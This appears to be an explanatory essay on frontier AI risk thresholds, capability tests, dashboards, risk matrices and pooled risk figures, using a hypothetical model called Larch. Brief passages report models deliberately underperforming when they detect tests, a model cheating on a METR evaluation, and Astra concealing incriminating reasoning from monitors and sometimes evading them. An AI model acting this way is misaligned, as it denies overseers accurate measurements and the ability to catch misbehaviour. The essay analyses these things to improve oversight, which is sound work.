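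A fixed baseline keeps the comparison from shifting as new models are released. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the releases they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

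### Should a risk threshold decide a release?

Despite these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk can't as easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A shared unit, such as expected deaths, also lets it compare cyber risks with biological ones. If separate teams set capability thresholds without that unit, one threshold might allow ten times as much risk as another without anybody noticing. A limit on harm leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better protections, whereas a rule requiring a particular filter could soon become outdated.

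The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. If experts' estimates for Larch ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the developer couldn't tell whether Larch met a limit of 1 in 10,000. Because a firm limit can't be argued with, the developer also has a reason to produce a low estimate, for example by arguing that gangs probably won't choose Larch. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into steps and asking separate assessors about each one, so that no single assessor controls the total. This would help with bias but wouldn't supply the data needed for a reliable estimate.

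Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but think it calls for a narrower limit. They think the case for a limit is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company that built a product on the model could be held accountable instead.

People also disagree about values, such as how to weigh a scientific advance against a small chance of many deaths. Companies already make that choice whenever they release a model, even if they haven't written down a limit.

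Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems sensible while risk estimates are so poor, because testers can at least check what a model can do. But a capability threshold set this way still depends on an uncertain risk estimate, and an executive who sees only the threshold is less likely to question that estimate.

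### From a threat model to a described ability

To set a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a developer uses its threat models to work out which capabilities would push the estimated risk above the limit. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if criminals can't get access to the model or potential victims have improved their defences.

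In OpenAI's framework, "High" capabilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, while "Critical" capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

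A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has concluded that Astra reaches this threshold. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many systems are "many", or whether a typical hospital is "reasonably hardened". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, so the wording may change.

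The thresholds for automated AI research contain more numbers. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research plausibly contributed a lot to the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so in Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

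A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human, or a pace of development, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. A threefold speedup in research could therefore meet Anthropic's speed test but not OpenAI's.

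Both speed tests are hard to interpret. To establish that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. OpenAI calls its test a lagging indicator. By the time it had several months of data, it would have been using the system for that long. Anthropic can act on a doubling it only expects, which allows an earlier warning but relies more on forecasting.

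### Where a warning level comes from

An indicative threshold turns the described ability into a score. Suppose Larch's developer gave the same 40 staged break-ins to security professionals, and those skilled enough to attack a hospital solved about 50%. The developer might then take 50% as the score where danger begins. This is a rough guess, because those professionals also have skills the test doesn't cover, such as hiding from a security team for weeks.

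A warning level of 35% would then leave a safety margin of 15 points. If a model scored just under 35% on a test like Larch's, its 95% interval would extend to about 46%. Chance in the selection of tasks and runs could use up 11 points of the margin, leaving only 4 for elicitation errors and better tools. The tool crashes imagined earlier would alone have lowered Larch's score by 7.5 points, which is more than the 4 that remain.

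The developer must also decide in advance whether to compare the score or the top of the interval with the 35%. Larch passes on its score of 30%, and the margin is there to absorb chance. It fails on the top of the interval, 40.5%, but that comparison allows for chance twice, so the developer could justify a higher warning level. OpenAI defines an indicative threshold as a predetermined level of performance, which doesn't specify which figure to use. Without a written rule, a team could choose whichever comparison gave the result it wanted.

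OpenAI also commits to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but it doesn't say how large they are. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out for Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), several weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. A margin like this can cover dangers that a test doesn't measure, but outsiders can't check how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

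### Matching a danger signal to a protection

A threshold also needs a planned response for when it is reached. In the risk-management scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much danger a model poses, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a protection works. The developer sets a threshold for each, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the developer can't meet the required level of control, it stops development or deployment until it can.

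For Larch, the risk indicator is the share of break-ins it solves. The control indicator could be how often people get attack code past its filter. If Larch's solve rate reached 35%, the developer would have to show that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past the filter succeed. That would take about 300 independent attempts without a success. Real attackers learn from each failure, so even that result would cover only the methods the testers had tried.

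Stelling and colleagues found no company with a clear public rule of this kind. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable levels for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what those safeguards should achieve: resisting attempts to get around them, catching misuse, and limiting access to trusted users. Its procedure also calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have unpublished numbers. Companies were sometimes more specific about protections against model theft. Google DeepMind, for instance, uses security levels developed by the research organisation RAND and explains why a given ability calls for a given level.

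The developer would also have to show that the pair keeps the residual risk below its risk threshold. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, with 50%, for linking its security levels to threat models. A company must state how much risk it accepts before it can complete this argument. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI says too little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

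### When precaution is worth its cost

If Larch's developer compares the score itself with the warning level, 30% is a pass. The developer still has to decide whether to release Larch without extra restrictions, which depends on how likely Larch is to be dangerous despite passing and how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let p be the chance that Larch has in fact reached the capability threshold. If the developer restricts a harmless Larch, it loses D, which includes lost sales and useful work that customers can't do. If it releases a dangerous Larch, it loses L more than it would have lost by restricting it. The expected cost of restricting is (1 − p)D, and the expected cost of releasing is pL. The two are equal when

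p* = D/(D + L).

Restricting Larch has the lower average loss when the probability that it is harmful is above p*, the action threshold. If D is 1 and L is 99, p* is 1/100, or 1%. The developer should then restrict Larch at any probability above 1%, even if it is very probably harmless.

OpenAI's recent precautions give some idea of what goes into D. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and Free Press Journal reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment. L is much harder to estimate, and it depends on whose losses count, since patients would bear much of the harm from a hospital attack. If the developer counted only its own losses and put L at 9, p* would rise to 10%, and the developer would accept ten times the chance of releasing a dangerous model.

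To find p, the developer starts with a prior, its estimate before the test. Suppose experience with similar models suggests a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous. The cyber test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of dangerous models score at or above the warning level, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that 90% of harmless models score below it. Among 1,000 models like Larch, the test would sort them as follows.

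| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above 35% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Score below 35% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

Larch's score puts it in the bottom row and lowers the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. That is still more than twice the action threshold, so the developer should keep some precautions in place. The top row shows that even a model that reached the warning level would be slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

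The developer reaches the same answer from its risk threshold if it assumes that a dangerous Larch, released without restrictions, would have a 1% chance each year of causing a deadly attack. The overall chance is then 2.4% of 1%, or 2.4 in 10,000, which is above its limit of 1 in 10,000.

The answer would change if a wrong release were less than about 40 times as bad as a needless restriction, or if the test caught at least 92% of dangerous models. The prior matters just as much and has the weakest evidence behind it. An executive who started with a prior of 2% would end at about 0.5% and release Larch, while a colleague who started at 10% would not release it, even though both had read the same test report correctly. A memo that gives the score without the prior omits the reason they disagree.

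The developer can also choose something between full release and full restriction. If a filter cut the extra loss from 99 to 33, the threshold p* would rise to about 2.9%, and the developer could release Larch with the filter on. This calculation leaves out the cost of the filter.

### Two tests can make the same mistake

The developer could instead run a second test, such as asking security experts to attempt a realistic attack using Larch. Suppose this test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and Larch passes it too. Of the 20 dangerous models that passed the first test, two would also pass the second, along with 729 of the 810 harmless ones. The chance that Larch is dangerous would fall to 2/731, or about 0.3%, and the developer could release it.

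This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. The second test must catch the 20 dangerous models the first one missed at the same rate as it catches dangerous models in general. But the first test may have missed them because its software didn't let them use their tools properly, or because they detected the test and deliberately underperformed. If the second test uses the same software or is just as easy to detect, it will probably miss many of the same models.

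In the worst case, the ten dangerous models that the second test misses would all be among the 20 that the first test missed. The chance of danger after two passes would then be 10/739, or about 1.4%, which is above the action threshold again. Even if the second test missed only eight of the 20, the chance would be slightly over 1%. The second test still has a sensitivity of 90% in all these cases, so readers couldn't detect the problem from its published accuracy.

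Two rounds of elicitation with the same tools can both understate a model's ability for the same reason. A second test is more valuable if a different team runs it with different software, or if it includes further training to bring out hidden ability. To estimate how much the two tests' errors overlap, the developer must run both on models whose abilities it knows from other evidence, and it may have few such models.

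### Fixed numbers or holistic judgement

Some of these problems are reasons to use a fixed numerical trigger. A company that commits to a number before testing can't raise its standard of proof once a launch date is near, and outsiders can check whether it kept the commitment. Stelling and colleagues object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" because such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it broke a commitment. A published number also makes it easier to notice when a company later weakens its standards.

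The argument for using judgement rather than a fixed numerical threshold is that the number may be wrong. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed a trigger set at a time horizon of 100 hours would have depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. Anthropic no longer specifies its tests in detail in advance because it thinks AI is changing too quickly. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, but admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

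OpenAI combines the two approaches. It sets indicative thresholds in advance, but decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. This discretion lets its advisers discount a score from a broken test, but it also lets them explain away an inconvenient score.

Koessler and colleagues describe a way to use numbers that keeps some of the advantages of both. Crossing a limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, get their permission, or run further tests, without settling the decision. Executives could still conclude that the alarm was false, but they would have to investigate first.

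A trigger like this doesn't cover models that score below the threshold. OpenAI's procedure would allow its advisory group to clear Larch at 30%, which would be a mistake given the costs and error rates assumed for Larch. The developer also needs a written standard for clearing a model, including the prior it used and how many dangerous models it expects the test to miss.

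## What a risk dashboard shows and how its colours can mislead

On a dashboard, Larch's cyber result could take up one short row.

| Threat | Status |
|---|---|
| Attack on hospital networks | Green: below threshold |

The label is accurate because Larch scored 30%, below the 35% warning level. An executive who saw only this row would probably conclude that Larch posed no cyber problem and could go into every planned product. The next table expands the row with a few more invented details.

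| Field | Entry for Larch | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A gang uses Larch to shut down hospital networks | Which safeguards to consider |
| Latest result | 30% of staged break-ins solved (40 tasks, 10 runs each) | Whether to start the response planned for the warning level |
| 95% interval | 19.5–40.5% | Whether to pay for more tasks |
| Elicitation effort | One team, three weeks, no extra training of the model | Whether another team should try with different tools |
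| Distance to warning level | Score 5 points below, top of interval 5.5 points above | How much to rely on the pass |
| Trend | Previous model solved 22% of the same tasks | How soon to prepare stronger safeguards |
| Safeguard status | Filter for attack code built but not tested | Whether to count on the filter |
| Coverage | Test settings match 3 of 5 planned products | Which products to hold back |
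| Age of evidence | Six weeks, with further training since | Whether to rerun the test |
| Owner | Head of cyber testing | Whom to question |
| Next action | Security experts attempt a realistic attack before the release meeting | Whether to wait for the result |

An executive who read this version would see that the test hasn't settled whether Larch is dangerous, and that nobody has tried to break the filter. They might still release Larch in the three products the test covers, or wait for the experts to try to break the filter. They would have no good reason yet to approve Larch for the other two products.

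The trend matters even if Larch is safe. Larch gained eight points on its predecessor, and if the next model gains another eight, it will score 38% and pass the warning level. The developer would then need a filter that works, so it should start testing the filter now. But if the testers gave Larch better tools than they gave the previous model, some of the eight points came from the tools.

"Filter built" is a weak entry for safeguard status because it doesn't show whether the filter works. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safeguards Report should match each route to severe harm with the protections against it, then cover how well those protections work, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information. A dashboard has no room for all of that, but it could at least show how many attacks testers tried on the filter and how many succeeded.

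### How test conditions change the colour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's testing and safeguards, contains results that would turn a dashboard cell green or red depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which it uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It based each test's indicative threshold on human experts' performance.

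| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the hands-on knowledge test, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, well below the threshold. Counting the questions it refused or only partly answered as correct raised its score to 54, well above the threshold. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, because refusals can hide what a model knows. Astra therefore exceeds two of the four thresholds on its original scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may now be too easy to be useful, but it decided to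 treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

Even the remaining test is not a clear pass, because chance could move the adjusted score by about nine points either way, and the top of that range is just above the 54% threshold. The nine-point figure is a rough estimate that counts each of the 108 questions once.

On some tests, a lower score is better. In one, Astra had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would mutate. The threshold was 9.40 and Astra's best score was 12.58, so it had not reached the threshold. Dashboard software that coloured every score above its threshold red would wrongly mark this row red.

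The test settings can also differ between rows. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which reflects most customers' use, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, but a good safety score at the lowest setting is little evidence of how safely the model behaves when a customer turns the reasoning up.

A change between two versions is also hard to interpret without an interval. OpenAI reported that the share of safe responses to one group of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) rose from 0.926 to 0.957 between two versions of GPT-5. The table has no intervals, so a reader can't tell whether the rise is more than chance.

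Comparisons across several system cards are riskier still. OpenAI warns that its policies, marking and test sets change, so scores from older cards generally aren't comparable with new ones. It also corrected some of Astra's published health results 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. A dashboard that had copied the original figures would have needed the same correction, so it helps to record the version and date of every result.

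### What OpenAI has shown the public

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework centred on a dashboard called the Scorecard, which OpenAI (2023) planned to update frequently. The Scorecard covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Each category had one rating before protections and another after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. A dedicated team would report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board.

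OpenAI could release a model only if all its ratings after protections were medium or below, and could develop it further only if all of them were high or below. A rise from low to medium therefore didn't affect whether OpenAI could release a model, but a rise from medium to high could block the release.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company ties each of the two remaining levels, High and Critical, to specific commitments and notes that the Scorecard has become the Capabilities Report.

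Dropping the lower levels makes the decision rule simpler but removes an early warning from the display. A model that more than doubled the productivity of skilled attackers on key tasks would have been rated medium for cybersecurity under the 2023 definitions, but under the current ones it could be labelled "below High", the same as a harmless model. Executives would have to look at the scores and their trend to see that the risk was rising.

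The rating labels still in use have also changed meaning. In 2023, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects. The 2025 version sets a lower threshold, requiring this only for "many" hardened critical systems. The ratings also used to describe risk, and a model that was still Critical after protections could not be developed further. They now describe capability, so OpenAI could release Astra as a Critical model once it judged the protections sufficient. A chart of OpenAI's cyber ratings from 2023 to 2026 would therefore put two different scales on one axis.

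OpenAI has also published results in a form closer to a dashboard. Its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) let visitors compare models on four kinds of text-based test, covering disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. One jailbreak score counted only the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each prompt. This better reflects how a model would fare against a determined attacker than an average over all techniques, most of which may be poor.

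eWeek reported that the models' rates of false answers on one set of short factual questions ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. Those look alarming for a product that people use to look things up, but OpenAI ran the test without web access and expected browsing to improve some of the results. A deployer whose product includes web search would need a separate test of that setup.

The company described the hub as a snapshot of a subset of its tests, and used the results internally as one part of its decisions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page instead lists system cards and updates for individual models, and readers open each document to find the results. The cards contain much more context than a page of scores, but someone comparing five models has to build the table and check whether the tests match.

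### How a risk matrix can put two dangers in the wrong order

Many organisations choose their dashboard colours with a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against severity. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists several uses for them, including ranking risks, justifying a proposal and showing that a protection works. A developer might use the following matrix.

| Likelihood | Under 100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths | Over 1,000 deaths |
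|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 1–10% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Amber |

Suppose the developer is worried about two events. One has a 0.9% chance of killing 100,000 people, and the other has an 11% chance of killing 110. The matrix colours the first amber and the second red, so the developer would deal with the red one first. But multiplying likelihood by deaths gives 900 expected deaths for the amber event, about 75 times as many as the 12 or so for the red one.

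Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this kind of reversal is a general weakness of matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates it with fuel leaks rated under an American military safety standard. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often get the same colour. In the developer's matrix, an 11% chance of one death is amber, and so is the 0.9% chance of 100,000 deaths, which has about 8,000 times as many expected deaths.

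Risk matrices work worst when the likely events are mild and the severe ones are rare. Cox showed that decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random choices. AI developers often face this pattern, since petty misuse is common and a catastrophe would be rare.

Recolouring the cells doesn't solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions a matrix must meet for its ranking to match the numerical one. One condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. The developer's matrix meets it, because every risk in a red cell has at least 10 expected deaths and every risk in a green cell has at most 10. The condition doesn't limit amber cells in this way, so the reversal can still happen.

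Colouring the bottom right cell red would catch the 0.9% chance of 100,000 deaths, but that cell also includes a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths, or about a millionth of an expected death. The matrix would then rate this tiny risk above a green risk of several expected deaths, and so fail even the weak condition. More rows and columns would reduce these errors, but the lowest row would always include likelihoods close to zero.

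Wide categories can also hide whether a protection helps. If a filter cut the chance of an attack killing 2,000 people from 9% to 1.1%, the risk would stay red. If a second measure then cut it from 1.1% to 0.9%, the risk would turn amber. A manager with a target for reducing red cells would have a reason to fund small reductions in risks near a boundary over large reductions that leave a cell red.

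Larch has a similar problem. Under the earlier assumptions, releasing it without restrictions would carry a 2.4 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. If such an attack killed 60, the matrix would colour the risk green because its likelihood is far below 1%. But that likelihood is more than twice the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer's cut-offs are too coarse to show whether Larch meets that limit.

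### The case for using a matrix anyway

Julian Talbot (2018), a defender of matrices, values them mainly as aids to discussion. In a risk workshop, a matrix can keep participants focused, make their priorities more consistent and direct decision-makers to the most important risks. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that a matrix can produce misleading ratings if its users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

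In another article, Talbot agrees with most of the critics' findings but argues that they test matrices without the information people bring to them. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. In a real workshop, somebody would presumably point out that one of the two events could kill 100,000 people, and the group could move it to the top of the list whatever its colour.

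This defence is fairly convincing for the workshop but much weaker for a dashboard. The workshop participants know which events they placed in the amber cell and what they argued about. An executive who receives the dashboard sees two colours and may never learn that the events differ by a factor of 75. The colour is also partly a matter of opinion. Cox points out that people must interpret "likely" and "severe", and that two users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk. He recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, which Talbot could probably accept. The developer could answer much of Cox's criticism by printing the likelihood and the number of deaths inside each coloured cell.

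Neither side has strong evidence on whether the display improves decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices do, despite their use in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction. A developer could test this on its own managers, using past cases where later evidence showed which models were dangerous. Half the managers would see only the green or red cell, the other half would see the full row, and the developer would compare their decisions. The cases should include some harmless models, because managers who rejected everything would also catch every dangerous one. The managers should also have realistic time limits, because the full row only helps if they have time to read it.

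### When green doesn't mean that someone checked

A green cell should mean that someone tested the system and found the result acceptable. On a badly designed dashboard, it can also mean that nobody ran the test, or that a monitor raised no alarm.

Untested systems are most likely to show as green when the software starts every cell as green and changes it only after a bad result. Larch's filter would then look as safe as one that had withstood 300 attacks, and the two products outside the cyber test would probably be green too. Grey would be a better default, and a cell could return to grey when its result got too old or the developer retrained the model.

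Developers sometimes have a reason to apply one system's test results to another. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model a strong proxy. It may well have been right, but a dashboard should label such a result as inferred and name the system OpenAI tested, so that readers can ask whether the extra computing power might change the result.

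A lack of alarms is harder to interpret than an alarm, because monitors can miss misbehaviour. An OpenAI system card reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A dashboard would show this as a falling line and probably a green cell. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

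The fall may partly reflect weaker detection, a possibility METR raised about future models. If an older and a newer model each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80% of the older model's misbehaviour but only 40% of the newer one's, the dashboard would show a fall from 80 flags to 40. In other OpenAI tests, Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade. Better behaviour therefore probably explains at least part of the fall, but the flag count can't show how much. The developer should display the monitor's catch rate on planted examples next to the number of flags, along with the share of activity the monitor covers. OpenAI, for instance, monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, which is not every conversation.

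Even a well-run test may not predict how often a model will misbehave in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with production data for models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. A dashboard row based on such a test may therefore be more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how many incidents a customer should expect.

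A deployer can count errors and incidents directly, but it still has to check that its staff notice them. Suppose a hospital uses Larch to draft summaries of patient records. Doctors review 5,000 drafts in a month and correct 100 of them, an override rate of 2%. Nobody reports an incident, so the dashboard cells for overrides and incidents are both green. A pharmacist then checks a random 200 of the original drafts against the records and finds serious mistakes in 12, or 6%. At that rate, about 300 of the month's drafts had serious mistakes. The doctors corrected at most 100 of these, so they missed most of them, and the low override rate was not a sign of good summaries. If the hospital then trained the doctors to read more carefully, the override rate would rise and its cell might turn red, even though patients would be safer.

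## What a single risk number leaves out

Even when a dashboard has a full row for every threat, the executive still has to combine the rows. A developer can do this in advance and report one figure, such as a safety score out of 100 or an overall chance of disaster. It might average the scores for different threats, combine the chances of different routes to harm, pool several experts' estimates, or turn a score into a pass or fail. Each of these steps discards information that could change the decision.

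### Averages hide the weakest protection

Suppose a developer scores a model's protections from 0 to 100, giving 95 for cyberattacks, 95 for biological weapons, 95 for fraud, and 20 for theft of the model. The average is about 76, which looks decent even though a thief who copies the model can strip out the filters that the other three scores depend on.

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a model scores 95 in three areas and 20 for protection against theft, which gives an equally weighted average of about 76. The developer could raise the average to 80 by improving the three other scores from 95 to 100, and the model would be as easy to steal as before. The average also depends on the weights. If theft had 70% of the weight, the original four scores would average 42.5.

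Reporting the lowest score would expose the problem, but a model that scored 20 against all four threats would get the same 20. The lowest score also means little unless the scales are comparable, which is unlikely if four teams each invented their own.

A total can also hide who bears the risk. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are especially vulnerable, as in schools, hospitals and prisons. A count of expected deaths would not reflect that difference.

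### Ten small risks can make a large one

Suppose a developer has found ten ways a model could contribute to a disaster, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is 9.6%. A rule that blocked any single risk above 5% would allow all ten.

The total depends heavily on the assumption that the disasters are independent. A shared cause would lower the total but make several disasters in the same year more likely. If theft of the model would lead to all ten disasters, and none could happen without it, the chance of any disaster would be only 1%, but all ten would then happen together. If the disasters were independent, the chance of even two in the same year would be about 0.4%.

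An executive also can't tell from the 9.6% what to fix. If all of the risk came from one route, one good safeguard could remove most of it. If it came from ten equal routes, closing one would only lower the total to 8.6%.

A single risk number assigns zero risk to any route to harm that nobody has thought of. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to let testers search for dangers without a fixed list of categories, and to revise the risk model when the testers find a new danger. For example, a model that learned no dangerous biology in training might still help a terrorist who gives it a long set of documents to work from.

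### Five experts, three answers

The probabilities often come from experts, who may disagree a lot. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model will contribute to a deadly attack next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The company can pool these estimates in several ways.

| Method | Pooled estimate | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (multiply the five, take the fifth root) | 0.5% | Each expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low |
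| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | The company wants to limit the influence of extreme answers |
| Arithmetic mean (add the five, divide by five) | 2.8% | Any of the five could be right, and the company can't tell which |

If the company's limit were 2%, the model would fail on the arithmetic mean and pass on the other two. Someone who chose the method after seeing the estimates could therefore determine whether the model passed.

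For a safety decision, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because one expert's extremely low estimate can't cancel out another's high one. With the geometric mean, if the lowest expert changed 0.01% to 0.0001%, the pooled estimate would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The arithmetic mean is instead sensitive to high estimates. The 10% estimate makes up 71% of the total, and without it the mean would fall to about 1%.

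None of the methods shows that the highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest. If five experts all said 1%, every method would give a pooled estimate of 1%, but an executive should treat that group differently from one that disagrees this much. Some members of the group that disagrees may know something the others don't, or may have understood the question differently, and it would be worth finding out which before the decision.

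### Either side of the line

Suppose two other models take Larch's cyber test and score 34% and 36%, a difference of eight successes in 400 attempts. A list of passes and fails would give them opposite results because the warning level is 35%.

With the within-task correlation assumed for Larch, each score has a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the models' true rates were 34% and 36% and each model were tested on its own new set of 40 tasks, their labels would be reversed about 18% of the time. The model that scored 36% also has the same label as one that scored 90%.

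A release decision is yes or no, so someone must eventually set a threshold. But if a tester sets it and reports only "pass" or "fail", that result may not help with other decisions. For example, an executive deciding how soon to build a better filter needs to know whether the model scored 34% or 4%.

### What value at risk measures

Banks have long used a single risk figure to run their business. JPMorgan popularised one called value at risk, or VaR, in the early 1990s, when its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page report on the whole bank's risk at 4:15 every afternoon. VaR expresses the risk of shares, bonds and currencies in one unit, the money the bank could lose.

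A value at risk (VaR) figure needs a period and a confidence level. A bank with a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so two portfolios with the same VaR can have very different losses on those days.

| | Loss on the best 95% of days | Loss on the other 5% | 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | Up to $10 million | $12 million | $10 million |
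| Portfolio B | Up to $10 million | $1 billion | $10 million |

A trader could move from A to B without changing the figure on the chairman's page.

A bank can also miss risks by measuring the VaR of each one separately. Suppose it makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing $100 million. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is under 5%. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the two loans together have a 95% VaR of $100 million. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it cleared each danger separately because its probability fell below a cut-off.

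The financial crisis of 2008 exposed these weaknesses. Many banks fed their models recent prices from a calm period, so the reported risk was low just as they were building up large holdings of mortgage securities. These securities rarely lost much until many of them lost a lot at once. At some large banks, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on dozens of days in 2008, instead of the expected two or three. The cut-off was too low, but even a correct one wouldn't have shown how large the losses beyond it could be.

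### How JPMorgan halved its risk figure in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. By 2012 the office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and helped push the whole bank over the bank's limit. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit.

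At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model. According to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back under its limit. The traders hadn't reduced the risk. Between the start of the year and the end of March, the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

Part of the fall came from a mistake. Staff calculated the new figure by copying data between spreadsheets, and, as Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reported, one formula contained an error that lowered the VaR. The bank's own task force found that the formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to use their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%, which made markets look about half as volatile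 as they were. The new model also differed from the old one by design, so the error may not explain the whole reduction.

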